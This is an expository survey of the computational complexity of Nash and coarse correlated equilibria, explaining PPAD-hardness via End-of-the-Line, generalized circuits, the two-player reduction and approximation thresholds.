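# The computational complexity of coarse correlated and Nash equilibria in one-shot and Markov games

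## Games, three kinds of equilibrium, and what it means to be hard to compute

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. An equilibrium is a way of playing in which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has what is now called a Nash equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. Computer scientists have since gathered strong evidence that no algorithm can find one in a reasonable amount of time for every such game. A computer can, however, quickly find a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser notion in which the players coordinate through a shared source of randomness.

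Both facts concern one-shot games. In a Markov game, or stochastic game, play runs over many steps, and at each step the current state and the players' joint action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that coarse correlated equilibria become hard to find in Markov games, even with two players, if the players must use the same joint strategy every time they reach a state. A Markov game with one state and one step is a one-shot game, and the definitions start with that case.

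### Nash equilibrium

The standard model of a one-shot game is the normal-form game, which is the full table of payoffs. There are $m$ players. Player $i$ has a finite set $A_i$ of actions, and when the players choose the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$, player $i$ receives the number $u_i(a)$. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over $A_i$. If all players draw their actions independently, each from their own mixed strategy, the joint action $a$ comes up with probability $x_1(a_1) \cdots x_m(a_m)$, and player $i$ can expect

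$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} x_1(a_1) \cdots x_m(a_m)\, u_i(a).$$

Write $x_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. The profile $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(a_i', x_{-i}) \le u_i(x) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

Checking deviations to single actions is enough, because the payoff of a randomised deviation is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions and so cannot exceed the best of them. Replacing the right-hand side of the inequality with $u_i(x) + \varepsilon$ defines an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

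The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts all payoffs between 0 and 1, so every profile is a 1-equilibrium. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses a stricter definition of ε-Nash equilibrium, in which every action that a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best action. This is usually called a well-supported equilibrium. Under the weaker condition above, a player may put a little probability on a terrible action as long as the average loss stays below ε.

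The tolerance ε is needed in practice because some games have only irrational equilibria, which a computer cannot write exactly as fractions. Nash described a simple three-player poker game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, though two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium. A small ε means that no player can gain much by deviating, but it does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. Goldberg reports a theorem of Etessami and Yannakakis that in a three-player game, even for exponentially small ε, an ε-equilibrium can be as far from every exact equilibrium as two distributions can be. Hardness results for ε-equilibria also apply to exact equilibria, since every exact equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium.

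### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player randomizes independently. Suppose instead that a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution σ over all joint actions and tells each player only their own part $a_i$. The players know σ but not what the others were told. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes this change as replacing one call to a random number generator per player with a single call for all of them.

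A player who hears a recommendation may ignore it. Let φ be any map from $A_i$ to $A_i$, that is, a complete plan for what to do on hearing each recommendation. The distribution σ is a correlated equilibrium (CE), a notion that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no such plan helps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(\varphi(a_i), a_{-i}) \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(a) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every map } \varphi.$$

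It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if the inequality holds for the constant maps, which ignore the recommendation and always play the same action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(a) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

Adding ε to the right-hand side gives the ε-CE and the ε-CCE. A player considering a deviation from a CE hears the mediator's recommendation before deciding whether to obey it, but with a CCE the player must choose beforehand between following the mediator blindly and committing to one fixed action.

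Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE. The second inclusion holds because the CCE condition is the CE condition restricted to constant maps. To prove the first, take a Nash equilibrium $x$ and let σ be the distribution that results when all players draw independently from it. Each player's recommendation is then independent of the other players' actions, so a player who follows the plan φ earns the average of $u_i(\varphi(a_i), x_{-i})$ over recommendations $a_i$. By the Nash inequality, none of these payoffs exceeds $u_i(x)$, so their average doesn't either. The same argument works with ε added to the right-hand side of the inequalities.

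Conversely, if a CCE σ is a product distribution, meaning that the players' actions are independent under it, then σ is a Nash equilibrium, because the CCE and Nash inequalities are identical in that case. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore define a Nash equilibrium as a CCE that is a product distribution. The independence requirement is the only difference between the two concepts, and it makes Nash equilibria hard to compute while CCE are easy. In the Nash condition, the unknowns are the $x_i$, and they are multiplied together. In the CCE condition, the unknowns are the numbers σ(a), and they enter linearly, with one inequality per player and action. Fast methods exist for systems of linear inequalities, and the algorithms that find CCE start from them.

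The game of Chicken shows how players can gain from correlation. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and one mixed equilibrium. If the opponent swerves with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $6p + 2(1-p)$ for swerving and $7p$ for going straight. Both equal 14/3 at $p = 2/3$. When both drivers swerve with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and they crash with probability 1/9.

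Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told either move, and expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying or (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from going straight. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a CE, and each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Each driver still swerves two times in three, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but they never crash.

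Taking each player's behaviour in a CE separately does not always give a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán works out the best CE of Chicken, which puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each of the cells where only one swerves. It gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. Each driver swerves with probability 3/4, but if they did so independently, going straight would give 5.25 and swerving only 5, so both would rather go straight.

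In Chicken, as in any game with two actions per player, every CCE is also a CE. Committing to go straight changes a player's action only when the recommendation was "swerve", so testing the two fixed actions already tests disobedience to each recommendation. With three actions, the concepts can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, suppose the mediator picks one of the three ties, each with probability 1/3. Both players always score 0. A player who commits to rock in advance faces rock, paper and scissors equally often and so averages 0, as does one who commits to paper or scissors. The distribution is therefore a CCE. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent was also told "rock", and can win by switching to paper. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this one switch gains 1/3 per round on average; a player who makes the corresponding switch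 on all three recommendations wins every round. The game's only CE is the uniform distribution over all nine action pairs.

A CCE is a poor prediction of what clever players would do with a mediator. It matters because players reach one on average if each merely learns, over many rounds, to do about as well as the best single fixed action would have done.

### How large a game is

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and theorists call such algorithms efficient and the problems they solve easy. A game with $m$ players and $n$ actions each has $n^m$ joint actions, and a payoff table lists that many numbers for every player. For two players the table is a pair of matrices, but for thirty players with two actions each it has more than a billion entries per player. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial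 in the size of the table may therefore be useless in practice, because the table is too large to write down.

To study many players, researchers therefore use games with short descriptions. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player interactions. Each ordered pair of players has an $n \times n$ matrix, so $m(m-1)n^2$ numbers describe the game. A game with thirty players and two actions each needs at most 3,480. In a graphical game, the players are vertices of a graph, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. If each player has at most $d$ neighbours, $n^{d+1}$ numbers per player suffice, so a game with thirty players, each with two actions and three neighbours, needs 480 in total.

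A short description of a game is useful only if we can compute expected payoffs from it efficiently. In a polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff from a mixed profile is the sum of their expected payoffs from each pairwise game, so it is easy to check whether the profile is an equilibrium. A more general representation lets an arbitrary Boolean circuit compute the payoffs. Goldberg notes that Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied these circuit games and found them hard to solve, but that finding their equilibria is no longer in the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fair comparison between equilibrium concepts therefore needs compact games whose equilibria are easy to recognise.

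### Why NP-hardness is the wrong tool

The usual way to argue that a problem has no fast algorithm is to prove it NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

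Much of the difficulty of SAT comes from formulas that have no satisfying assignment. A game always has a Nash equilibrium, so only the search for one remains. Nimrod Megiddo used this to prove that the search is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose we could efficiently turn any formula into a game, and efficiently read off from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula is satisfiable. Then for any unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium of its game would serve as a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, because anyone could build the game, check the equilibrium and read off the answer. NP would therefore equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Complexity theorists consider this nearly as unlikely as P = NP.

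Megiddo's argument requires that a solution always exist. Goldberg points out that it is NP-complete to find a Nash equilibrium that guarantees a player some given payoff, since such an equilibrium may not exist. The argument also requires that a solution be quick to check. A travelling salesman always has a shortest tour, and finding it is NP-hard, but the sceptic in Megiddo's argument would have no known quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest.

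The combination of guaranteed existence and efficient checking thus protects Nash equilibria from NP-hardness. A search problem is total if every instance has a solution, and TFNP is the class of total search problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in TFNP, as *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) notes. To check a proposed pair of strategies, one compares each player's payoff with that of every alternative action. Measuring hardness inside TFNP requires a different yardstick from SAT. The yardstick should be a problem that always has a solution for some simple reason and yet seems hard to solve.

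### End-of-the-Line and the class PPAD

The measure of hardness used here comes from Papadimitriou's 1994 work and is based on a search problem. In a directed graph where every vertex has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, the edges form separate paths and cycles, and some vertices may be isolated. Given a vertex where a path starts, the task is to find another vertex where a path starts or ends.

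*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) gives a short counting argument that one must exist. Every arrow leaves one vertex and enters another, so there are as many outgoing arrows as incoming ones. If one vertex has an arrow out and none in, another must have an arrow in and none out.

The search is trivial when the graph is written out in full, so the difficulty comes from graphs too large to write down. In End-of-the-Line, the vertices are all strings of $n$ bits, and the input is two Boolean circuits, a successor circuit $S$ and a predecessor circuit $P$, each mapping $n$-bit strings to $n$-bit strings. There is an arrow from $v$ to $w$ when $S(v) = w$, $P(w) = v$ and $v \ne w$. The all-zeros string is the known starting point, so $P(0^n) = 0^n$ while $S(0^n) \ne 0^n$. The task is to find a string $x$ with $P(S(x)) \ne x$, which marks the end of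 a path, or with $S(P(x)) \ne x$ and $x \ne 0^n$, which marks another beginning.

Here is an instance with three bits.

| $v$ | $S(v)$ | $P(v)$ | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | the given start |
| 001 | 001 | 100 | end of a path |
| 010 | 111 | 111 | on a cycle |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | inside a path |
| 100 | 001 | 100 | start of a path |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | inside a path |
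| 110 | 110 | 011 | end of a path |
| 111 | 010 | 010 | on a cycle |

Drawn out, the graph is

000 → 101 → 011 → 110

100 → 001

010 → 111 → 010

and the solutions are 110, 100 and 001. To check 110, say, one computes $S(110) = 110$ and then $P(110) = 011$, which is not 110, so no arrow leaves it. Two evaluations of small circuits settle the matter, and they would settle it just as quickly if the strings had a hundred bits. Finding a solution is another affair. With a hundred bits there are about $10^{30}$ vertices, and somebody who follows the path from the start at a billion steps per second may need some forty trillion years to reach its end.

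Any of the three solutions is acceptable, and this is essential. If the task were to find the end of the path that begins at 000, the only answer would be 110, and there would be no obvious way to verify it except to walk the path. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) treats that version as a separate problem, Other End of This Line, which apparently lies outside TFNP. It is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

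Reductions let us compare other problems with End-of-the-Line. A total search problem X reduces to another, Y, if there are polynomial-time computable functions $f$ and $g$ such that $f$ turns every instance $I$ of X into an instance $f(I)$ of Y, and $g$ turns every solution of $f(I)$ back into a solution of $I$. A fast algorithm for Y then yields a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X.

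Goldberg gives an old example from game theory, which shows that symmetric games are no easier to solve than general two-player games. In a symmetric game, the two players have the same actions and would swap payoffs if they swapped places. Given any two-player game with $n$ actions each, we can add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive without changing the equilibria. The function $f$ then builds a symmetric game with $2n$ actions, in which each player chooses a role, row or column, and an action for that role. If the players pick different roles, they receive the payoffs of the original game. If they pick the same role, both receive 0. In an equilibrium, the players cannot both be certain to pick the same role, since either would gain a positive payoff by switching. So with positive probability one plays as row and the other as column. The function $g$ takes the first player's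 probabilities on row actions and the second player's on column actions, and rescales each set to sum to 1. The result is an equilibrium of the original game.

PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, since every other problem in PPAD then reduces to it too, by composing reductions. It is PPAD-complete if it is PPAD-hard and also belongs to PPAD. Reducing a problem to End-of-the-Line shows only that it is no harder than End-of-the-Line, so a proof of hardness needs a reduction in the other direction.

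Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in PPAD. Rubinstein's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) traces membership in PPAD to the special structure of the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which finds an exact equilibrium but sometimes takes exponentially many steps. Hardness is much more difficult to prove because a payoff table contains no circuits, so the proof has to construct games that simulate them. The problem remains PPAD-complete for ε-approximate equilibria, even when ε shrinks only as fast as a fixed power of one over the size of the game.

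### How much a PPAD-hardness result is worth

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems require more than polynomial time. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make all of PPAD easy. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, partly for this reason and partly because, in 2011, there were only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. The argument for still taking it seriously was that End-of-the-Line allows arbitrary circuits, and fast algorithms seem unable to analyze general circuits.

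There is now better evidence that PPAD is hard. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) derives the hardness of PPAD from the assumed hardness of two problems that cryptographers already trust to be hard: learning with errors, in which one must recover a secret from noisy linear equations, and squaring a number repeatedly modulo a large integer, which seems to have no shortcut. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) avoided such assumptions by working in an idealised setting, the random oracle model, where everybody, including the solver, can query one common random function. They constructed instances of a PPAD problem that are easy to generate but that any solver limited to polynomially many queries solves with only negligible probability. Real computers use concrete hash functions instead of a random one, and whether a standard cryptographic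 assumption can replace the oracle is still open. Even so, a fast general algorithm for PPAD would have to exploit the inner workings of the circuits, since treating them as black boxes fails.

Some results about equilibria need a sharper conjecture, about how much time End-of-the-Line takes and not only whether that time is polynomial. It was modeled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number $n$ of variables. That hypothesis is false. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recount in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is slightly less than exponential but far more than polynomial. The corresponding hypothesis for PPAD is that End-of-the-Line takes time $2^n$, up to logarithmic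 factors in the exponent, where $n$ is now the size of the circuits. Deng and colleagues observe that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it, because savings of that size fall within the logarithmic factors.

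## Why Nash equilibria are hard

Nash's proof that every game has an equilibrium gives no method for finding one. It rests on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set (a cube, say) into itself must leave at least one point where it was. In a version of 1951, Nash applied the theorem to the set of all mixed profiles. For a profile $x$, let

$$g_{i,a}(x) = \max\{0,\; u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\}$$

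be what player $i$ would gain by switching to action $a$, and let the function $f$ change the probability of that action to

$$f(x)_i(a) = \frac{x_i(a) + g_{i,a}(x)}{1 + \sum_{b} g_{i,b}(x)}.$$

The function raises the probability of every action that would earn the player more than their current mixture, then rescales. At a Nash equilibrium all gains are zero, so $f(x) = x$. Conversely, if $f(x) = x$, each player $i$ uses at least one action that earns no more than the average $u_i(x)$, so its gain is zero. The function divides this action's probability by $1 + \sum_b g_{i,b}(x)$, which leaves it unchanged only if the sum is zero. No action then offers a gain, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

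Applying $f$ repeatedly leads to a fixed point in some games but not in others. In Chicken, if both drivers start by swerving half the time, the probability of swerving rises to 0.6, then to 0.63, and on towards the equilibrium value of 2/3. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If they start by showing heads with probabilities $1/2 + a$ and $1/2 + b$ for small $a$ and $b$, one application of $f$ changes these to roughly $1/2 + a + b$ and $1/2 + b - a$, which is about $\sqrt 2$ times as far from the equilibrium as before.

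A slower method always works, and it shows why the problem is in PPAD. In two dimensions, the method cuts the region into tiny triangles and colours each corner with one of three colours, according to the rough direction in which $f$ moves it. In a triangle with all three colours, the three movements nearly cancel, so an approximate fixed point is close by. To find such a triangle, the method walks from triangle to triangle, crossing only edges whose ends have colours 1 and 2. A triangle with such an edge has exactly two of them if its third corner has colour 1 or 2, and only one if the third corner has colour 3. The triangles therefore form paths, and the walk can stop only at a three-coloured triangle or at the border of the region. With exponentially many triangles, this is an instance of End-of-the-Line.

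### Hiding a path in a continuous function

The walk through the triangles reduces finding a Nash equilibrium to End-of-the-Line. Proving hardness requires the reverse reduction, which *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives. The paper starts from the circuits of an End-of-the-Line instance and constructs a continuous function whose fixed points all lie at ends of paths. It then builds a network of arithmetic gates that evaluates the function, a game with many players that simulates the network, and finally a game with few players.

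The function acts on a three-dimensional cube, which a grid divides into tiny cubes, exponentially many along each side. Each vertex of the graph has its own line segment inside the cube, and for every arrow another line connects the segments of its two vertices. In three dimensions, the lines can pass each other without touching.

Each tiny cube has a displacement, the direction in which the function moves its centre. Away from the lines, this is the backward displacement $(-\alpha, -\alpha, -\alpha)$ for some tiny $\alpha$. A sheath of tiny cubes surrounds each line, and these have the forward displacements $(\alpha, 0, 0)$, $(0, \alpha, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \alpha)$. The function interpolates between centres, so the displacement at any point is a weighted average of those at nearby centres. The average can be zero only if all four displacements contribute. Inside a sheath the backward displacement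 is missing, and on its outer surface the backward displacement meets at most two of the forward ones. All four meet only where a line stops, so an approximate fixed point reveals the end of a path. The known start must not create an approximate fixed point, so its line emerges from the border of the cube, where the function already uses forward displacements to keep points from leaving.

The function also has a short description, because one can find the displacement of any tiny cube by running the circuits $S$ and $P$ a few times to learn whether a line passes there.

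### Generalized circuits

Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit may contain cycles, so a gate's output may feed, through other gates, into its own input. Each node has a value in $[0,1]$ and is the output of exactly one gate. The task is to find values that satisfy all gates at once, each up to an error ε. Chen, Deng and Teng introduced the problem. Three types of gate suffice. Below, $a$ and $b$ are the values of the input nodes and $c$ is the value of the output node.

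| Gate | Parameters | Condition on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\zeta \in [0,1]$ | $\lvert c - \zeta \rvert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Scaled sum | $\xi_1, \xi_2 \in [-1,1]$ | $\lvert c - \min\{1, \max\{0,\, \xi_1 a + \xi_2 b\}\} \rvert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Comparison | none | $c \ge 1-\varepsilon$ if $a < b - \varepsilon$; $c \le \varepsilon$ if $a > b + \varepsilon$; otherwise any value |

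Many papers use more gate types. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) defines nine, including separate gates for copying, adding, subtracting and the logical operations. The three types above can simulate the others with a somewhat larger error. For instance, NOT $a$ is $1 - a$, and $a$ OR $b$ is the truncated sum $a + b$.

The comparison gate leaves its output free near ties because otherwise some circuits would have no solution. Suppose a gate compares a node $x$ with 1/2 and its output is $x$ itself. The gate requires $x = 1$ if $x$ is below 1/2 and $x = 0$ if $x$ is above 1/2, so only $x = 1/2$ can be a solution. An exact comparison would rule that out too, because it would have to output 0 or 1 at the tie. The problem is a total search problem only because the output is free there, which lets Brouwer's theorem guarantee a solution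 for every circuit. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *PURE-CIRCUIT*, make the same point with three NOT gates in a ring, which have no consistent values if every node must be 0 or 1.

A circuit can be forced to find a fixed point. Three nodes hold the coordinates of a point, and the gates compute the displacement there, add it to the point, and feed the result back into the three nodes. The values are consistent only if the displacement is nearly zero, which makes the point an approximate fixed point.

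Because $S$ and $P$ operate on bits while the nodes hold real numbers, computing the displacement requires gates that extract the binary digits of a coordinate one at a time. If the value is 0.7, comparing it with 1/2 gives the digit 1. Subtracting 1/2 and doubling gives 0.4, so the next digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.8, so the digit after that is 1. Each doubling also doubles the accumulated error, so reading $n$ digits requires an accuracy of about $2^{-n}$.

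Sometimes a value falls so close to 1/2 that the comparison gate may output anything, which makes every later digit meaningless. No gate can correct this, so Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou evaluated the displacement at many slightly shifted copies of the point and took the average. Only a few copies can be near a boundary between tiny cubes, so their errors barely affect the average.

### Games that do arithmetic

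A game can simulate such a circuit with one player for each node. Each node's player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the node's value is the probability that the player chooses 1. Each gate also has an auxiliary player, $w$.

In the gate for a scaled sum, $w$ expects the target value $\xi_1 a + \xi_2 b$ from playing 0 and $c$ from playing 1. The output player earns 1 for choosing the opposite action to $w$ and 0 otherwise. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, players use only actions whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. If $c$ exceeds the target by more than ε, then $w$ always plays 1, so the output player always plays 0 and $c = 0$. This is possible only if the target is negative, in which case 0 is the correct truncated value. If $c$ is below the target by more than ε, the same reasoning gives $c = 1$, which is possible only if the target is above 1. Otherwise $c$ lies within ε of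 the target. A constant gate works the same way, with $w$ earning ζ from playing 0.

In a comparison gate, $w$ expects $a$ from playing 0 and $b$ from playing 1, and the output player earns 1 for matching $w$. If $b$ is larger by more than ε, both always play 1. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, $w$ may mix the two actions in any proportion, and so may the output player. No choice of payoffs prevents this, which is the second reason why the gate must leave its output unspecified in this case.

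Many gates can take the same node as input without affecting it, because a gate's inputs affect only the payoff of player $w$, and $w$ affects only the output player. Each player's payoff depends on at most three others and is a sum of pairwise terms, so the game is both graphical and polymatrix. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives a solution to the circuit, which gives a fixed point, which in turn gives the end of a path.

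The game still has a player for every gate. The last step replaces these players with two, who can be thought of as lawyers. One represents all node players, and the other represents all auxiliary players. Each lawyer chooses one client and an action for that client, and receives that client's payoff. This works because no client's payoff depends on other clients of the same lawyer.

Without a further incentive, the lawyers would neglect the less profitable clients, so the construction adds a second game with much higher stakes. Each lawyer's clients are numbered from 1 to $N$. Whenever the two lawyers pick clients with the same number, one lawyer pays the other a large sum. As in matching pennies, each must then be unpredictable, so both pick every client with probability close to $1/N$. The extra payment does not depend on the action chosen for the client, so a lawyer still picks the actions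 that are best for that client. The construction of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first needed four players, and Chen and Deng later reduced the number to two.

This result gives economists who use Nash equilibria to predict behaviour reason to worry. Rubinstein argues that if a centralized algorithm designed to find an equilibrium fails, selfish agents are even less likely to converge to one on their own.

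### How large the error may be

The proof above needs an exponentially small $\varepsilon$, because the gates must read $n$ binary digits from one number. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that two-player games are hard even when $\varepsilon$ is one over a polynomial in the number of actions. They replaced the three-dimensional cube with a high-dimensional one that has only a few small cubes along each side, so the circuit needs only a few digits of each coordinate. Their theorem implies that no algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

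The reduction from many players to two does not easily extend to larger ε. A lawyer places only a fraction $1/N$ of its probability on each client, so a mistake that lowers a client's payoff by 1 lowers the lawyer's payoff by about $1/N$. A tolerance of ε for the lawyers therefore becomes a tolerance of roughly $N\varepsilon$ for the clients, and $N\varepsilon$ must stay below 1.

With many players, hardness holds even at constant ε: Rubinstein proved that generalized circuits are PPAD-hard for some constant ε, and hence that approximate equilibria of polymatrix games are too. He did not calculate the constant, which would have been extremely small. Deligkas and colleagues proved that generalized circuits are hard for every constant ε below 1/10, by reducing from a simpler problem with only logical gates. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos have now shown that, under the nine-gate definition,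 generalized circuits are PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε ≥ 1/6. At ε = 1/2 the problem is trivial, since the value 1/2 at every node satisfies every gate.

With the nine-gate list, a solution for one ε can fail for a larger ε. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give the example of a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5. At ε = 1/6, the input does not count as a 0, so the output can take any value. At ε = 0.2, the input does count as a 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. An algorithm for ε = 1/6 therefore does not automatically work for ε = 0.2, and they had to treat the larger values separately. The constant, scaled-sum and comparison gates do not have this problem, because each of their conditions only becomes weaker as ε grows.

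Researchers have located the boundary for several kinds of game with many players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Problem | PPAD-hard for every constant ε below | Easy from |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized circuit (nine gate types) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Well-supported equilibrium, polymatrix game | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ε-Nash equilibrium, graphical game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Well-supported equilibrium, graphical game | 1 | 1 |

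The easy solutions in the last two rows are trivial. In a graphical game with two actions per player, everyone can choose between their actions with a fair coin to get a 1/2-Nash equilibrium, and every profile is a 1-well-supported Nash equilibrium. So in graphical games with many players, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than these unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria of polymatrix games, Deligkas and colleagues left a gap between the hardness result, which holds for ε up to 0.088, and an algorithm that achieves ε = 1/3.

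### Two players and a constant error

With only two players, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium with constant error appears to be easier than the hardest problems in PPAD. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gave a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for it in 2003. The algorithm works because every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes uniformly over a short list of actions.

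To see why, take an exact equilibrium $(x, y)$ of a game with $n$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Draw $k$ actions at random from $y$, with repetitions allowed, and let $\hat y$ be the uniform mixture over the list. Against $\hat y$, the payoff of a given row is an average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the row's payoff against $y$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. Draw a list from $x$ in the same way to get $\hat x$. There are $2n$ rows and columns in all, so the chance that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $4n e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$, which is below 1 once

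$$k > \frac{2 \ln (4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

So some pair of lists must be accurate for every row and column at once. Every row in $\hat x$ comes from $x$, so it is a best reply to $y$ and earns $v$ against $y$. Against $\hat y$, it earns at least $v - \varepsilon/2$, and no row earns more than $v + \varepsilon/2$. The row player can therefore gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and the same holds for the column player.

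The algorithm tries every pair of lists of length $k$ and checks each one. There are at most $n^{2k}$ pairs, so the running time is $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically in $n$. The algorithm is impractical. With a thousand actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lists have 1,659 entries, and the number of pairs has nearly ten thousand digits. It matters for theory because, if the two-player problem were PPAD-hard for some constant $\varepsilon$, the algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time.

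The best one can hope to prove, then, is that quasi-polynomial time is necessary, and that requires an assumption about how long End-of-the-Line takes. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed the exponential-time hypothesis mentioned earlier, known as ETH for PPAD, which is that solving End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(s)}$ for circuits of size $s$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, every algorithm for finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player games takes time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$, which matches the sampling algorithm except for the $o(1)$ term.

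Rubinstein's proof has to keep the lawyers' payoffs from being diluted as the problem grows. Suppose a problem has $m$ variables, each involved in a few constraints. If each lawyer picks and assigns values to a block of $\sqrt m$ variables instead of a single one, two random blocks have about one constraint in common, so the payoffs no longer shrink as $m$ grows. But each lawyer then needs about $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions. Rubinstein's reduction turns an End-of-the-Line instance of size $s$ into a game with $n = 2^{s^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions. Then $s$ is about $(\log n)^2$, and a running time of $2^s$ becomes $n^{\log n}$.

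The fixed-point problem is difficult to divide into blocks. One player's mixed strategy encodes a point $x$ and the other's has to encode $f(x)$, but each payoff depends on only $s^{1/2+o(1)}$ coordinates. Rubinstein first showed that End-of-the-Line remains hard when each step changes only a few bits and each of those bits depends on only a few others. He then wrote the vertices in an error-correcting code so that, away from the solutions, $f$ noticeably moves a constant fraction of the coordinates rather than just one. Finally, he attached proofs that a player can construct and check by reading only a small part of the encoded vertex.

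Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, studies approximate equilibria whose error $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the game grows. The sampling algorithm's running time has $1/\varepsilon^2$ in its exponent, but earlier lower bounds had only $1/\varepsilon$. Those bounds are weaker because two blocks of $k \approx \log n$ variables share only about $k^2/m$ constraints. This forces $\varepsilon$ to be about $k^2/m$, so $m$ is about $(\log n)^2/\varepsilon$.

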